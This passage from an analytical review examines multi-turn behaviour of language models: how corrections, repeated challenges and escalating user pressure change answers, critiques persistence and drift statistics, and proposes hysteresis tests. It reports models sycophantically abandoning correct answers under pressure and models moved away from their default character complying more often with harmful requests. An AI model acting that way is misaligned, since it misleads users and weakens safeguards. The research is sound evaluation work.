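In natural logarithms, a shift of 6.31 units multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 550. But the shift doesn't by itself indicate an error. A model that handles the correction perfectly can still assign "Tuesday" a higher probability than a day that nobody has mentioned. If it favors "Thursday" by 20 units, the old mention can add 6.31 units to "Tuesday" without visibly changing the answer. The drop from 14.66 to 6.31 is more informative because it shows that the models reduce a value's influence when the user replaces it.

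Other evidence does connect old mentions to actual errors. Dokme and Heck took conversations in which a model had used an outdated value in a search, and ran the search again with the old mention blocked. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) by Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) by Llama-8B. Blocking random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

Right after a correction, all eight models depended more on the new mention of a value than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. Those four may still have been using the new value, because once someone has repeated it in a later turn, the model no longer needs its first mention.

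The model can't rewrite its activations at "Tuesday", but it can still avoid the error. Tokens after the correction can draw on both days and on the word "sorry", so the model can work out the current value before it answers. Larger models are much better at this. Dokme and Heck gave models pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue about which value applied, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Llama-70B succeeded on 72% of pairs and Qwen-7B on 3%. Random guessing would give 25%, so Qwen-7B must usually have chosen the same value whatever the cue. The larger models were also right in 76% to 82% of the cases where the classifier was wrong, so they had information the classifier couldn't extract.

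Training also helps. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer in early turns and to match its own single-message behavior at the end, which raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to maintain a short running memory instead of relying on the growing transcript. These models did better than ones trained on full histories, even when both received the full history in the test. Lin and colleagues' mixed results with summaries therefore may not apply to models trained to summarize for this purpose.

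### Options that arrive one at a time

The options in a multiple-choice question can also be spread over several turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on three sets of medical questions with a procedure called stick-or-switch. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer. In each later turn, the user offers another wrong answer and asks the model whether it will stick to its choice or switch. The model passes only if it keeps the correct answer until no options are left.

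On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy was 57.4% when models saw all the answer options at once and 41.0% when they saw them one at a time. GPT-5.2 fell only from 90.5% to 89.8%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 73.6% to 56.3%.

Three Qwen 3 models account for much of the average drop on MedQA, which is about 7.5 points without them instead of 16.4. The versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters ended at 5.9%, 6.0% and 5.9%, close to the 6.25% chance of winning four coin tosses in a row. On another set of questions, they scored between 12.8% and 12.9%, close to the 12.5% chance of winning three in a row. Such similar results from models of different sizes suggest that the models answered the stick-or-switch question almost at random, or that the software misread their replies.

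Guo and colleagues sampled each reply with some randomness, so even a model with no bias towards new suggestions could lose some accuracy. A model that picks the correct answer 95% of the time in each of four independent choices would get all four right only 81% of the time. With all the options in one message, the model chooses only once, so it has one chance of a random error instead of four.

In a second version, Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer, so the model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept to it. They report that the rate of correct abstention on MedQA fell by an average of 32.4 points from a baseline in which all the options were shown at once. This figure is unreliable because the baselines in their table are identical, for every model and question set, to the accuracy values from the version that includes the correct answer. The baselines also conflict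 with the text, which describes abstention by Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as near or below chance when all the options appear together, while the table lists both above 60%. The final abstention rates don't depend on the baseline and are low for most models. GPT-5.2 kept to "none of the above" in 69.5% of MedQA questions, and GPT-4o did so in 41.0%.

Sticking with an answer is only desirable if the model switches when a better one is available. Guo and colleagues therefore took cases where a model had correctly answered "none of the above" and then offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 switched to the right answer 93.1% of the time and to a wrong one 4.2% of the time. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 accepted a wrong answer 20.1% of the time and GPT-4o 53.0%.

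In Guo and colleagues' MedQA results, 12 of the 17 models accepted the right answer at least 10 points more often than a wrong one. The other five were the same three Qwen 3 models and the two smallest models in the study. These results don't support the paper's description of most models as tending towards "blind switching", in which a model accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often.

The main stick-or-switch test always presents the correct answer in the first turn, so its results combine the effect of order with the effect of being asked repeatedly. An experimenter could separate the two effects by introducing the correct answer first, second, third or last equally often, letting the model continue after a wrong choice, and ending every conversation with the same question about all the options.

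## Persistence and drift over many turns

Some researchers record a model's behavior at every turn of a conversation, because the last answer doesn't show how the behavior changed along the way. They want to find out whether it gets stuck in one pattern, keeps moving away from its starting point, or settles at a new level.

### Adding up the chances of no change

*Old Habits Die Hard* treats a conversation as a chain of states, with each answer in one of two states depending on whether a particular behavior occurred. The behaviors are hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (here, trusting a confident user who is wrong or doubting an unsure user who is right). The paper tests three open models in 100 conversations on each of six question sets.

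The method estimates the probability that the behavior recurs right after it occurs and the probability that it stays absent right after it was absent. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the requests that follow a refusal and answers 60% of those that follow an answer. The two probabilities sum to 1.4. The 0.4 above 1 is the difference between the refusal rate after a refusal (80%) and the refusal rate after an answer (40%). If the next state did not depend on the previous one, these rates would be equal and the sum would be 1.

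The average sum across the six sets was 1.31. It was close to 1.6 for refusal and about 1.1 for hallucination. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered four of the sets, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40. *Old Habits Die Hard* takes the high average as evidence that a model's past behavior makes it more likely to behave the same way in later answers.

### Persistence without memory

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model with no memory can produce the same sums. Suppose a model's answers are independent of one another, and it is wrong 90% of the time on one topic and 30% of the time on another. If half the conversations are about each topic, the model is wrong 60% of the time overall, and two consecutive answers are both wrong with probability (0.9² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.45. The chance of an error after an error is therefore 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. The chance of a correct answer after a correct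 answer is 0.25/0.4, or 0.625. These two probabilities sum to 1.375, which is higher than the paper's average, although within either topic they sum to exactly 1.

The conversations in *Old Habits Die Hard* are prone to this problem because the procedure follows each question with the most similar unused one. A request for help with a scam will often come right before a similar request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other, even in separate chats.

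An experimenter could separate the two explanations by also asking each question in a clean context and checking whether the previous answer predicts anything that the clean-context answer does not. Assigning histories at random, as in Armstrong's experiment, would also work. The paper does neither, and its limitations section states that the work does not strictly demonstrate causality. It does include two partial checks, one that randomizes the question order and one that compares answers to the same question after different previous states.

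| Behavior and question set | Similar questions in a row | Random order | Same question (Llama-3.1-8B only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

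In random order, the average sum fell to 1.06. *Old Habits Die Hard* attributes this to changes of topic disrupting the carryover. But shuffling also removes the similarity between neighboring questions, so a model without memory would show the same fall. The small remaining excess is better evidence than the original 1.31 that one answer influences the next, but it too could come from drift. If refusals become more common as a conversation goes on, neighboring answers will tend to match without either affecting the other.

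The same-question check used a pool of only 200 questions, so each one came up in several conversations. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same context should give the same answer. When Llama-3.1-8B answered one question in two ways, the difference must therefore have come from the conversation history, apart from small numerical noise in the computation. When neighboring questions were similar, this happened with 9% to 33% of repeated questions, depending on the set. History clearly changes some answers, but the previous answer may not be responsible, because something earlier in the conversation could have changed both that answer and the current one.

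Even if the original sums measured only carryover, the influence they imply would fade quickly. In a two-state chain, the influence is multiplied at each further answer by the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. A refusal that raises the chance of another in the next answer by 58 percentage points raises the chance of a refusal two answers later by 0.58², or 34 points, and five answers later by about 7 points.

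*Old Habits Die Hard* nevertheless describes models as "geometrically trapped" by their history. Its evidence is the angle, for each behavior, between the model's average activations at the start of answers that show the behavior and at the start of answers that don't. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across models and question sets, its rank correlation with the persistence sum was 0.78. But when the questions were in random order, the persistence mostly disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. The angle seems to show how differently a model represents refusing and complying, and a large difference doesn't by itself make either state hard to leave.

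### Asking again and again

A two-state chain can also describe accuracy. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions and then sent the same message nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On math word problems, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to 19.1%.

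As a control, He and colleagues had Gemini answer 500 of the questions nine more times without any challenge. Its accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the challenges rather than the growing transcript.

Their chain has two rates: the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, and the chance that a wrong one turns right. Long-run accuracy is the second rate divided by the sum of both. If each challenge turns 6% of the right answers wrong and 2% of the wrong answers right, accuracy approaches 0.02/0.08, or 25%, whether it starts at 90% or at 5%. This can explain why repeated challenges slightly raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which it started at about 10% and so had few right answers to lose.

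The long-run figures extrapolate well beyond the data. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the chain predicts an eventual accuracy of 25.8%, but the observed accuracy never fell below 36.4%. At that pace, it would take more than 60 repetitions of the question for accuracy to come within one percentage point of the prediction. The chain also assumes that every question has the same switching rates. If the model switches often on some questions and rarely on others, accuracy will level off once the frequently switched answers reach a stable mix of right and wrong, possibly far above the predicted level.

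### Does drift have a restoring force?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at an equilibrium instead of growing without limit. They gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone while the user pushed increasingly hard, over eight turns, for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, the model played a customer who wanted to buy a product or change a flight.

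In the rewriting task, the divergence fluctuated around 15 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Dongre and colleagues explain this by a restoring force that pulls a model back when it has drifted too far. To test for one, they fitted the equation

*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *D*(*t*)

where *D*(*t*) is the divergence at turn *t*. A negative *b* means that high divergence tends to fall at the next turn, and the equilibrium is −*a*/*b*. Every fit gave a negative *b*.

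Independent dice rolls would also pass this test. After a six, the next roll is on average 2.5 lower, and after a one it is on average 2.5 higher, so the fitted *b* is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5, even though no roll affects the next. Any series of independent random values around a constant gives a slope of −1, a correlation of about −0.71 and an *R*² of 0.5. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05, the rank correlation −0.75 and the *R*² 0.49. One would expect these values if the divergence at each turn were a fixed level plus fresh noise, with nothing pulling it back.

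Some of the other fits are further from these values, but each seems to be based on only seven changes between turns, too few to establish much. One of these fits, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, contradicts the theory. Its slope was −2.44, so a deviation from the equilibrium would change sign and grow by 44% at every turn.

The remaining finding is that divergence did not keep rising over eight turns. This is weaker evidence about drift than it seems, because the measure compares two different models. Divergence would stay constant if both models drifted in the same way, and it would be high from the first turn if they merely wrote in different styles. Comparing the test model with its own behavior in a clean context would avoid both problems.

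Dongre and colleagues also reminded the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7. This lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of a consistent downward shift. A reminder also pushes against the conflicting requests while leaving them in the transcript, so it differs from withdrawing the cause.

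### Where conversations between models end up

An attractor is a state that a system reaches from various starting points and returns to after a disturbance. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the topic's average so that the remaining differences would reflect the models.

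When copies of the same model debated each other, the debates started out similar across models and then diverged, with each model's debates moving toward their own region. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and models also diverged when they had no side to defend. The regions correspond partly to habits of speech. When a judge model rated how much each reply commented on the conversation itself, from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 and the next-highest model averaged 0.12.

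Ko and Geiping support their account with a separation score, which exceeded 1 for every model. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbor, divided by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own center. But the score can never be below 1, and it can exceed 1 even when two models' endpoints overlap completely. Suppose two models both end half of their debates at 0 and half at 2 on some scale. The average squared distance between the two sets of endpoints is 2, and each set's average squared distance from its center is 1, so the score is 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plotted paths, the repeated runs and the habits of speech are better evidence for distinct regions than this score.

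When different models debated each other, their last replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68.0% for the pair GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for the pair Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. The models influenced each other unequally. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved 27%.

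Ko and Geiping also had the models rate their opinion on a five-point scale after every turn. Without assigned sides, the models' opinions leveled off at different points rather than growing steadily more extreme. With assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their stance whichever side they had, while Grok's stance stayed strong.

These results show that conversations repeatedly end in the same regions, which is one of the two properties of an attractor. They don't test the other, whether conversations return to those regions after a disturbance, because every model kept the same partner from the first turn to the last. An experimenter could test this by letting Claude Haiku debate GPT-4.1 nano for ten turns, replacing Haiku with a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, and checking whether the replies move back to GPT-4.1 nano's usual region.

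### Changed opinions

Geng and colleagues measured models' opinions before and after a long interaction. In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that one of them would refuse on safety grounds. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs, DeepSeek V3.1 44.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B 24.4%.

Each belief was a choice between two statements, so some answers would change even without a debate. A model that chose at random each time would change half of its answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how confidence changes over a conversation, measures this background variation by repeating each question five times in separate contexts. It compares the spread of those answers with the changes over five turns of a single conversation with neutral follow-ups.

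Random variation can't explain one of Geng and colleagues' results. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its beliefs when another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. If a model's two answers were independent draws with the same probabilities, they would differ at most half of the time, so the conversation must have caused a rate this far above 50%.

Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds and then leveled off, while their behavior, measured by the actions and software tools they chose, kept changing as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. *AMEL*, which put up to 50 scripted verdicts before a new item, also found that most of the effect was present early. For each kind of history, the average score was nearly the same after 5 turns as after 50. But a flat average can hide continued change in a particular model. In a follow-up that read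 probabilities directly, Llama 3.2 3B became more likely to answer "yes" between turns 5 and 50, by 4 points after mostly-no histories and by 13 after mostly-yes ones.

Reading books and other long texts also changed models' political opinions, generally moving them towards the politics of what they had read. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions after reading. To test whether particular arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues took three conservative texts that had changed 90% of Grok's answers on ten topics and deleted up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each topic. The edited texts still changed between 83% and 90% of the answers. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information, although a text of up to 80,000 words can make the same case in the sentences that remain.

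Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each interaction and leave open how long the changes last.

### Movement away from the default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to measure drift in its character. They had three open models play hundreds of roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the direction from the average role to the model's normal behavior as an assistant. A model's position on this axis shows how closely it resembles its default character at that moment.

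Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of subject. The tested models stayed close to their default during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mainly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. If so, the apparent drift would mostly reflect changes in the user's messages. The 10% figure is consistent with this, because consecutive messages on one subject are similar and so reveal little about the change between them. However, the conversation also affects the latest message, since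 a user who has just received a strange, poetic reply will write differently from one who has received a checklist. Sending an identical message after a coding conversation and after a philosophical one would separate the message's effect from that of the history.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the start of the conversation by assigning Qwen 3 32B and the other models a role. They then asked an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default assistant, the more often the models complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role instruction was still in the context, so this doesn't show that a character persists after the instruction that produced it is gone.

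Models can also drift in the other direction, towards their default behavior, even while the instructions or steering that changed their behavior remain in place. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models were instructed to be sarcastic or cold and then talked for 100 turns. The sarcastic versions became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer, and both moved closer to how the same model behaves without such instructions. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports a faster change in experiments that steered models towards particular values. With one of the four steering methods, a model that had moved towards valuing power again favored universalism, its original preference, by the seventh turn.

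### A new level is not yet hysteresis

To detect hysteresis, an experimenter has to lower the pressure at some point, which the main experiments on drift did not do.

| Experiment | What it measures | Does the cause go away? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Accuracy over nine challenges | No, the challenges continue to the end |
| Dongre and colleagues | Divergence from GPT-4.1 over eight turns of rewriting | No, reminders only oppose it |
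| Ko and Geiping | Style, content and stance over 20 turns | No, the partner stays the same |
| Geng and colleagues | Share of opinions changed after ten rounds | No, the measurement follows immediately |
| Lu and colleagues | Distance from the default assistant over up to 15 turns | No, each conversation keeps its subject |

Suppose two models each start at 41% accuracy and settle at 25% while a user keeps asking "Are you sure?" The user then stops challenging them and later asks the original questions again. One model returns to 41% and the other stays at 25%. Only the second shows hysteresis, but the two records were identical until the challenges stopped, so more turns of the same challenge would not have distinguished them.

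A stable accuracy level doesn't imply that the starting point matters. In the earlier chain with rates of 6% and 2%, accuracy reaches 25% whether it starts above or below that level. If the user stops pushing back and both rates fall to zero, accuracy stays where it is. If the model instead reconsiders when the pushback stops, accuracy can recover completely. The rates measured under pressure don't show what the rates will be without it.

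Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, came closer to removing the cause. GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps, and at one step Kaplanski inserted a passage designed to redirect it. Software then clustered the texts by similarity. With 400 inserted tokens, about 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same starting prompt. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. The passage therefore accounted for about 32 of the 67 percentage points.

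Kaplanski also counted the runs that left their cluster when the passage was inserted and were still outside it at the end. With a 400-token passage, the share was 36% when the context held only the latest 12,000 characters, which usually excluded the passage by the last step, and about 50% when the context held everything. With a 1,500-token passage and the full context, it was 75% to 80%. Much of the lasting change thus depended on the passage remaining in the context. Where the passage had dropped out, the model's own replies to it could have kept the text on its new course, but some of those runs would probably have left their cluster anyway.

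## Raising pressure and then lowering it: how a hysteresis test works

A hysteresis test raises one influence in steps, lowers it through the same steps, and compares the two responses at each level. In a conversation, the influence is the user's pressure and the response is the model's answer. Pressure applied through text is much harder to remove than the magnetic field physicists use.

### The test on a magnet

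The experimenter puts a piece of unmagnetized iron in a coil and raises the current, which raises the field, until the iron's magnetization stops growing. The experimenter then lowers the field to zero through the same values, reverses its direction, and brings it back. On a graph of magnetization against field strength, the measurements form one curve, or branch, for the rising field and another for the falling field. In a magnet with hysteresis, the two branches form a loop.

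When the field returns to zero, some magnetization remains. The reverse field that cancels it is the coercive field. The loop area sums the difference between the branches over the whole range. Dhar and Sabhapandit (2025), in *Hysteresis in magnets*, write this area as *A* = −∮ *M dh*, where *M* is the magnetization and *h* is the field. The area equals the energy the magnet loses in each cycle.

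Some systems produce a loop in the opposite direction, with the falling branch below the rising one, so the area should have a sign. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026) simulates a self-regulating artificial agent and pairs each rising run with a falling run that uses the same random numbers. It reports the signed area of every pair, with a confidence interval for the average. The individual areas show whether the loops agree in direction, which a graph of two average curves can't show.

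### Lag or two stable states

As in the mathematical model of AI assistance described earlier, a loop can come from lag alone. Dhar and Sabhapandit analyze a single spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down. Its average magnetization moves towards equilibrium at a rate *Γ* while the field oscillates at a frequency *ω*. If the field is weak, the loop area is proportional to

*Γω* / (*Γ*² + *ω*²)

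The area is largest when *ω* equals *Γ*. Sweeping ten times slower or ten times faster gives about a fifth of that area, because the spin nearly keeps up with the field in the slow sweep and hardly responds before the field turns around in the fast one. The same pattern occurs in memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past voltages. *How Memristors Work* (Bisquert, 2026) uses the sweep speed that gives the largest loop to estimate how quickly such a component responds.

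Other magnets have a loop that doesn't shrink to nothing in slow sweeps, because they have two stable states at the same field. A simple equation for this, with the constants set to 1, is

*dM*/*dt* = *M* − *M*³ + *h*

With no field, the magnetization can rest at +1 or −1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest disturbance moves it toward one of those two values. A system with two stable states separated by an unstable one is bistable. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) applies this definition to networks of language models. If the magnet starts at −1 and the field increases, the magnetization stays negative until the field passes 0.385, then jumps to a positive value. When the field decreases again, the magnetization stays positive until the field falls below −0.385. At a field of 0.2, the magnetization therefore depends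 on whether the field was raised or lowered to that value, and waiting longer doesn't remove the difference because both states are stable there.

An experimenter can therefore repeat the sweep and hold each level for longer. If the loop closes, it came from lag, but if it remains, the system may have two stable states. The field also has to be strong enough to switch the magnet. A sweep that peaks at 0.3 would leave this magnet near −1 throughout, and the experimenter would miss its second state.

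Random disturbances complicate the test further. At any temperature above absolute zero, heat eventually pushes a magnet from one state to the other, so the hysteresis loop can close during an extremely slow sweep even if the magnet is bistable. A language model that samples its replies at random could also change state by chance in a long enough conversation.

### Hysteresis in speech perception

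Psychologists have used the same test on people. In *Categorization and Learning in Speech Perception as Dynamical Processes*, Tuller describes a 1994 experiment with the words "say" and "stay". If a recording of "say" has a long enough silence after the "s", listeners hear "stay". Tuller and three colleagues lengthened this silence from 0 to 76 milliseconds in 4-millisecond steps and then shortened it back to 0, while listeners reported the word they heard at each step. Other runs began at 76 milliseconds and went the opposite way.

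Listeners switching words at the same length of silence in both directions, as they would if only the sound mattered, was the rarest result. In many runs they kept hearing the current word past that point, which is hysteresis, and in just as many they switched back early, which is a contrast effect. Averaging all the runs could have hidden both effects. When each listener did only one run, hysteresis was more than three times as common as any other pattern, so the contrast effect seems to develop with experience of the sounds.

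Hysteresis could also come from a habit of pressing the same key. To test this, the researchers found the step at which a listener switched. If it was the sixth, for example, they played the first sound five times, then jumped to the sixth and continued from there. This sequence and the gradual one both gave the listener five chances to press the first key, but hysteresis became more common only with the gradual one. In a conversation, an experimenter could likewise repeat the mildest objection several times before a strong one and compare the result with a gradual escalation of the same length.

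In *Categorization of Ambiguous Sentences as a Function of a Changing Prosodic Parameter* (Raczaszek, Tuller and colleagues, 1999), listeners judged the meaning of "Pat or Kate and Bob will come". Depending on the pauses and vowel lengths, the sentence means either that Bob will certainly come or that he will come only with Kate. The researchers changed this timing step by step in one direction and then back. Of 20 runs, 13 showed hysteresis, 6 showed contrast, and 1 had the same switching point in both directions. If hysteresis and contrast were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 6 would occur about one time in six.

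A second experiment is more convincing. Of its 40 runs, 26 showed hysteresis and 6 showed contrast. Such a split would rarely occur by chance, although the runs were not fully independent because each listener contributed four. Both counts also leave out listeners whose judgments didn't clearly follow the timing when the sentences came in random order.

In the second experiment, listeners also took longer to answer just before they switched than three steps earlier, as one would expect if the first interpretation was losing stability. *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes* (van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt, 2003) recommends checking for several signs of an abrupt transition rather than just one.

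People can create a false hysteresis loop by repeating their last response or answering late. Hock and Schöner (2010), in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*, avoid this by stopping each sweep at a different point and asking for a report only after it stops. In one example, viewers watched spots of light that appeared to move either vertically or horizontally, depending on their spacing. At an intermediate spacing, one viewer always saw horizontal motion if the sweep had started at the horizontal end, and mostly saw vertical motion if it had started at the vertical end.

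Repeated questions are an even bigger problem with a language model because its earlier answers stay in the context. The experimenter can copy the conversation at each step, ask the test question in the copy, and continue the original without the question.

### What the parts of the test become in a conversation

| Magnet | Conversation |
|---|---|
| Field strength | Strength of the user's latest push towards an answer |
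| Magnetization | Probability or log-odds of that answer |
| Time at each field strength | Number of turns at each pressure level |
| Magnetization that remains at zero field | Residual gap |
| Coercive field | Opposing pressure needed to restore the clean-context answer |
| Loop area | Total difference between the falling and rising branches |

The speed of the sweep is measured in turns, not minutes, because nothing changes for the model between messages. Holding the pressure at one level therefore means sending more messages of the same strength. But ten requests to reconsider may add up to more pressure than one, so a slower sweep may also apply more pressure overall. This problem doesn't arise when testing a magnet, because holding the field at a fixed value doesn't make it stronger.

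Grading the pressure is also difficult because a model may not respond more strongly at each step of an obvious scale, such as one that runs from mild doubt to flat contradiction to claims of authority. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested this on nine models in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or whether an AI wrote it. After a model gave its verdict, the user pushed for the opposite one at one of four levels: mild doubt (L1), a counterargument (L2), an appeal to expert authority (L3) or an invented consensus of reviewers (L4). The user repeated the same kind of push for ten turns.

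| Task and scale | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of responses (WildGuard), two options | 28.0% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 29.0% |
| Safety of responses (WildGuard), five-point scale | 11.9% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 39.5% |
| Refusal of political requests, two options | 26.9% | 36.0% | 40.7% | 69.2% |
| AI-written text (MAGE), two options | 41.2% | 44.3% | 41.4% | 70.7% |

The share of verdicts that changed rose steadily from L1 to L4 in only two of the 14 tasks, and in ten tasks a counterargument changed fewer verdicts than mild doubt. L1 and L4 also affected different items. The rank correlation between the items that changed under each was only 0.36, so L4 isn't just a stronger version of L1.

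*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven leading models and found almost no relation between their rankings under an opposing opinion and under a bare challenge, so a common scale for all models is hard to justify. A better approach is to choose one type of message, write several versions of it, and measure how far each version shifts a given model's log-odds when used alone. The experimenter can then number the pressure levels by their measured effect.

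Some of the levels in *Jagged Judges* also add possible evidence to the pressure. A counterargument may contain a good reason, and a claim that three independent reviewers disagree would be evidence if it were true. A model that gives these messages some weight isn't necessarily giving in to the user. A sweep that tests pressure alone should use messages without reasons or claims about what others think.

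### Existing tests stop before the way down

*Jagged Judges* tests L1 to L4 in separate conversations, so its results show the response at each level but don't form a continuous rising branch. The separation is still useful because it prevents carryover between levels. On average, verdicts under L1 to L3 hardly changed after the second turn, and those under L4 settled around the fourth, which suggests how long to hold each level in a hysteresis test. Verdicts on the five-point scale changed more gradually than yes-or-no verdicts, so tests that use the scale may need to hold each level longer.

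Another condition, L5, mixed the four kinds of push in random order over ten turns. It changed fewer verdicts than L4 alone in 13 of the 14 tasks. *Jagged Judges* suggests that weaker tactics dilute the strong one, but L5 also contained fewer of the strongest pushes. Comparing L4 after three weaker levels with the same L4 message in a fresh conversation would show whether gradually increasing the pressure changes L4's effect.

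Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) come closer to a rising branch in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They tested 17 models in five-turn conversations of three kinds. In the debates, they assigned the model a position and the user sent the same disagreement four times, so the pressure stayed level. In conversations about stereotypes, the user first cited personal experience, then said that many others shared it, then cited outside evidence, and finally suggested that the trait was innate. In conversations about false assumptions, the user moved from uncertainty to confident repetition, anecdotes and disbelief.

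In the stereotype conversations, the strength of a push and its position always change together. If a model gives in at the fourth turn, the cause could be the cited evidence or the number of earlier pushes. In many conversations, the model also failed too early to test the later steps. Hong and colleagues measure the turn at which a model first fails, and a model that never fails scores about 5. The highest average in the stereotype conversations was 2.73, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o averaged 1.23.

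Even constant pressure may not produce a constant response. In the debates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed sides an average of 2.63 times out of a possible four, although the user's message never changed. A single reading of such a model at each pressure level could create or hide a loop by chance, so the experimenter would need many repeated runs.

*FIGS* (2026), a newer test of multi-turn sycophancy, points out that Hong and colleagues never give the model a valid reason to change its position, so their scores can't distinguish a model that resists empty pressure from one that never changes its mind. A sweep should include a separate condition in which the user gives good evidence.

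Other tests adapt the pressure during the conversation. In *SPINE* (2026), each challenge responds to the model's previous reply, for up to 25 turns. *Jagged Judges* also includes an adaptive version, in which another model writes the challenges. This version changed about half of the verdicts by turn ten, with no sign of leveling off. Adaptive tests can reveal weaknesses that fixed scripts miss. But a model that keeps its answer receives different messages from one that changes it, so the experimenter can't bring the pressure back through the same levels.

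None of these tests has a falling branch, so, like the main experiments on drift, they can't show hysteresis.

### Lowering pressure adds text

A physicist can return a magnet to its starting conditions by turning the field off, at least as far as the field is concerned. After a user stops pushing a language model, the context still contains the earlier pushes, the model's replies, and the message that ended the pressure. The pressure can therefore return to zero only if we count just the latest message. The total pressure in the context can't fall unless someone deletes text.

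A message can also mean something different on the way down. "I'd lean towards B" is a mild push at the start of a conversation, but after "You're wrong, it's obviously B", the same words may sound like a concession. A fair comparison needs identical wording on both branches, but that doesn't make the two messages equivalent.

There are several ways to end the pressure, and they test different things.

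| How the pressure ends | What the context contains afterwards | What the next answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| The user falls silent about the disputed answer | The pushes, the replies and some neutral turns | Whether the influence fades as the conversation moves on |
| The user retracts the claim | The pushes, the replies and the retraction | Whether the model applies the retraction |
| The user argues the other way | Pushes in both directions | How much opposing pressure restores the original answer |
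| The experimenter deletes turns | Only the remaining turns | Which turns carried the influence |

The closest equivalent to switching off a field is for the user to stop applying pressure. The model replies only when it receives a message, so the user has to send something neutral or change the subject. A control conversation of the same length without any pressure can test whether these extra turns themselves affect the answer. Shnaidman found a gap close to zero in such a control.

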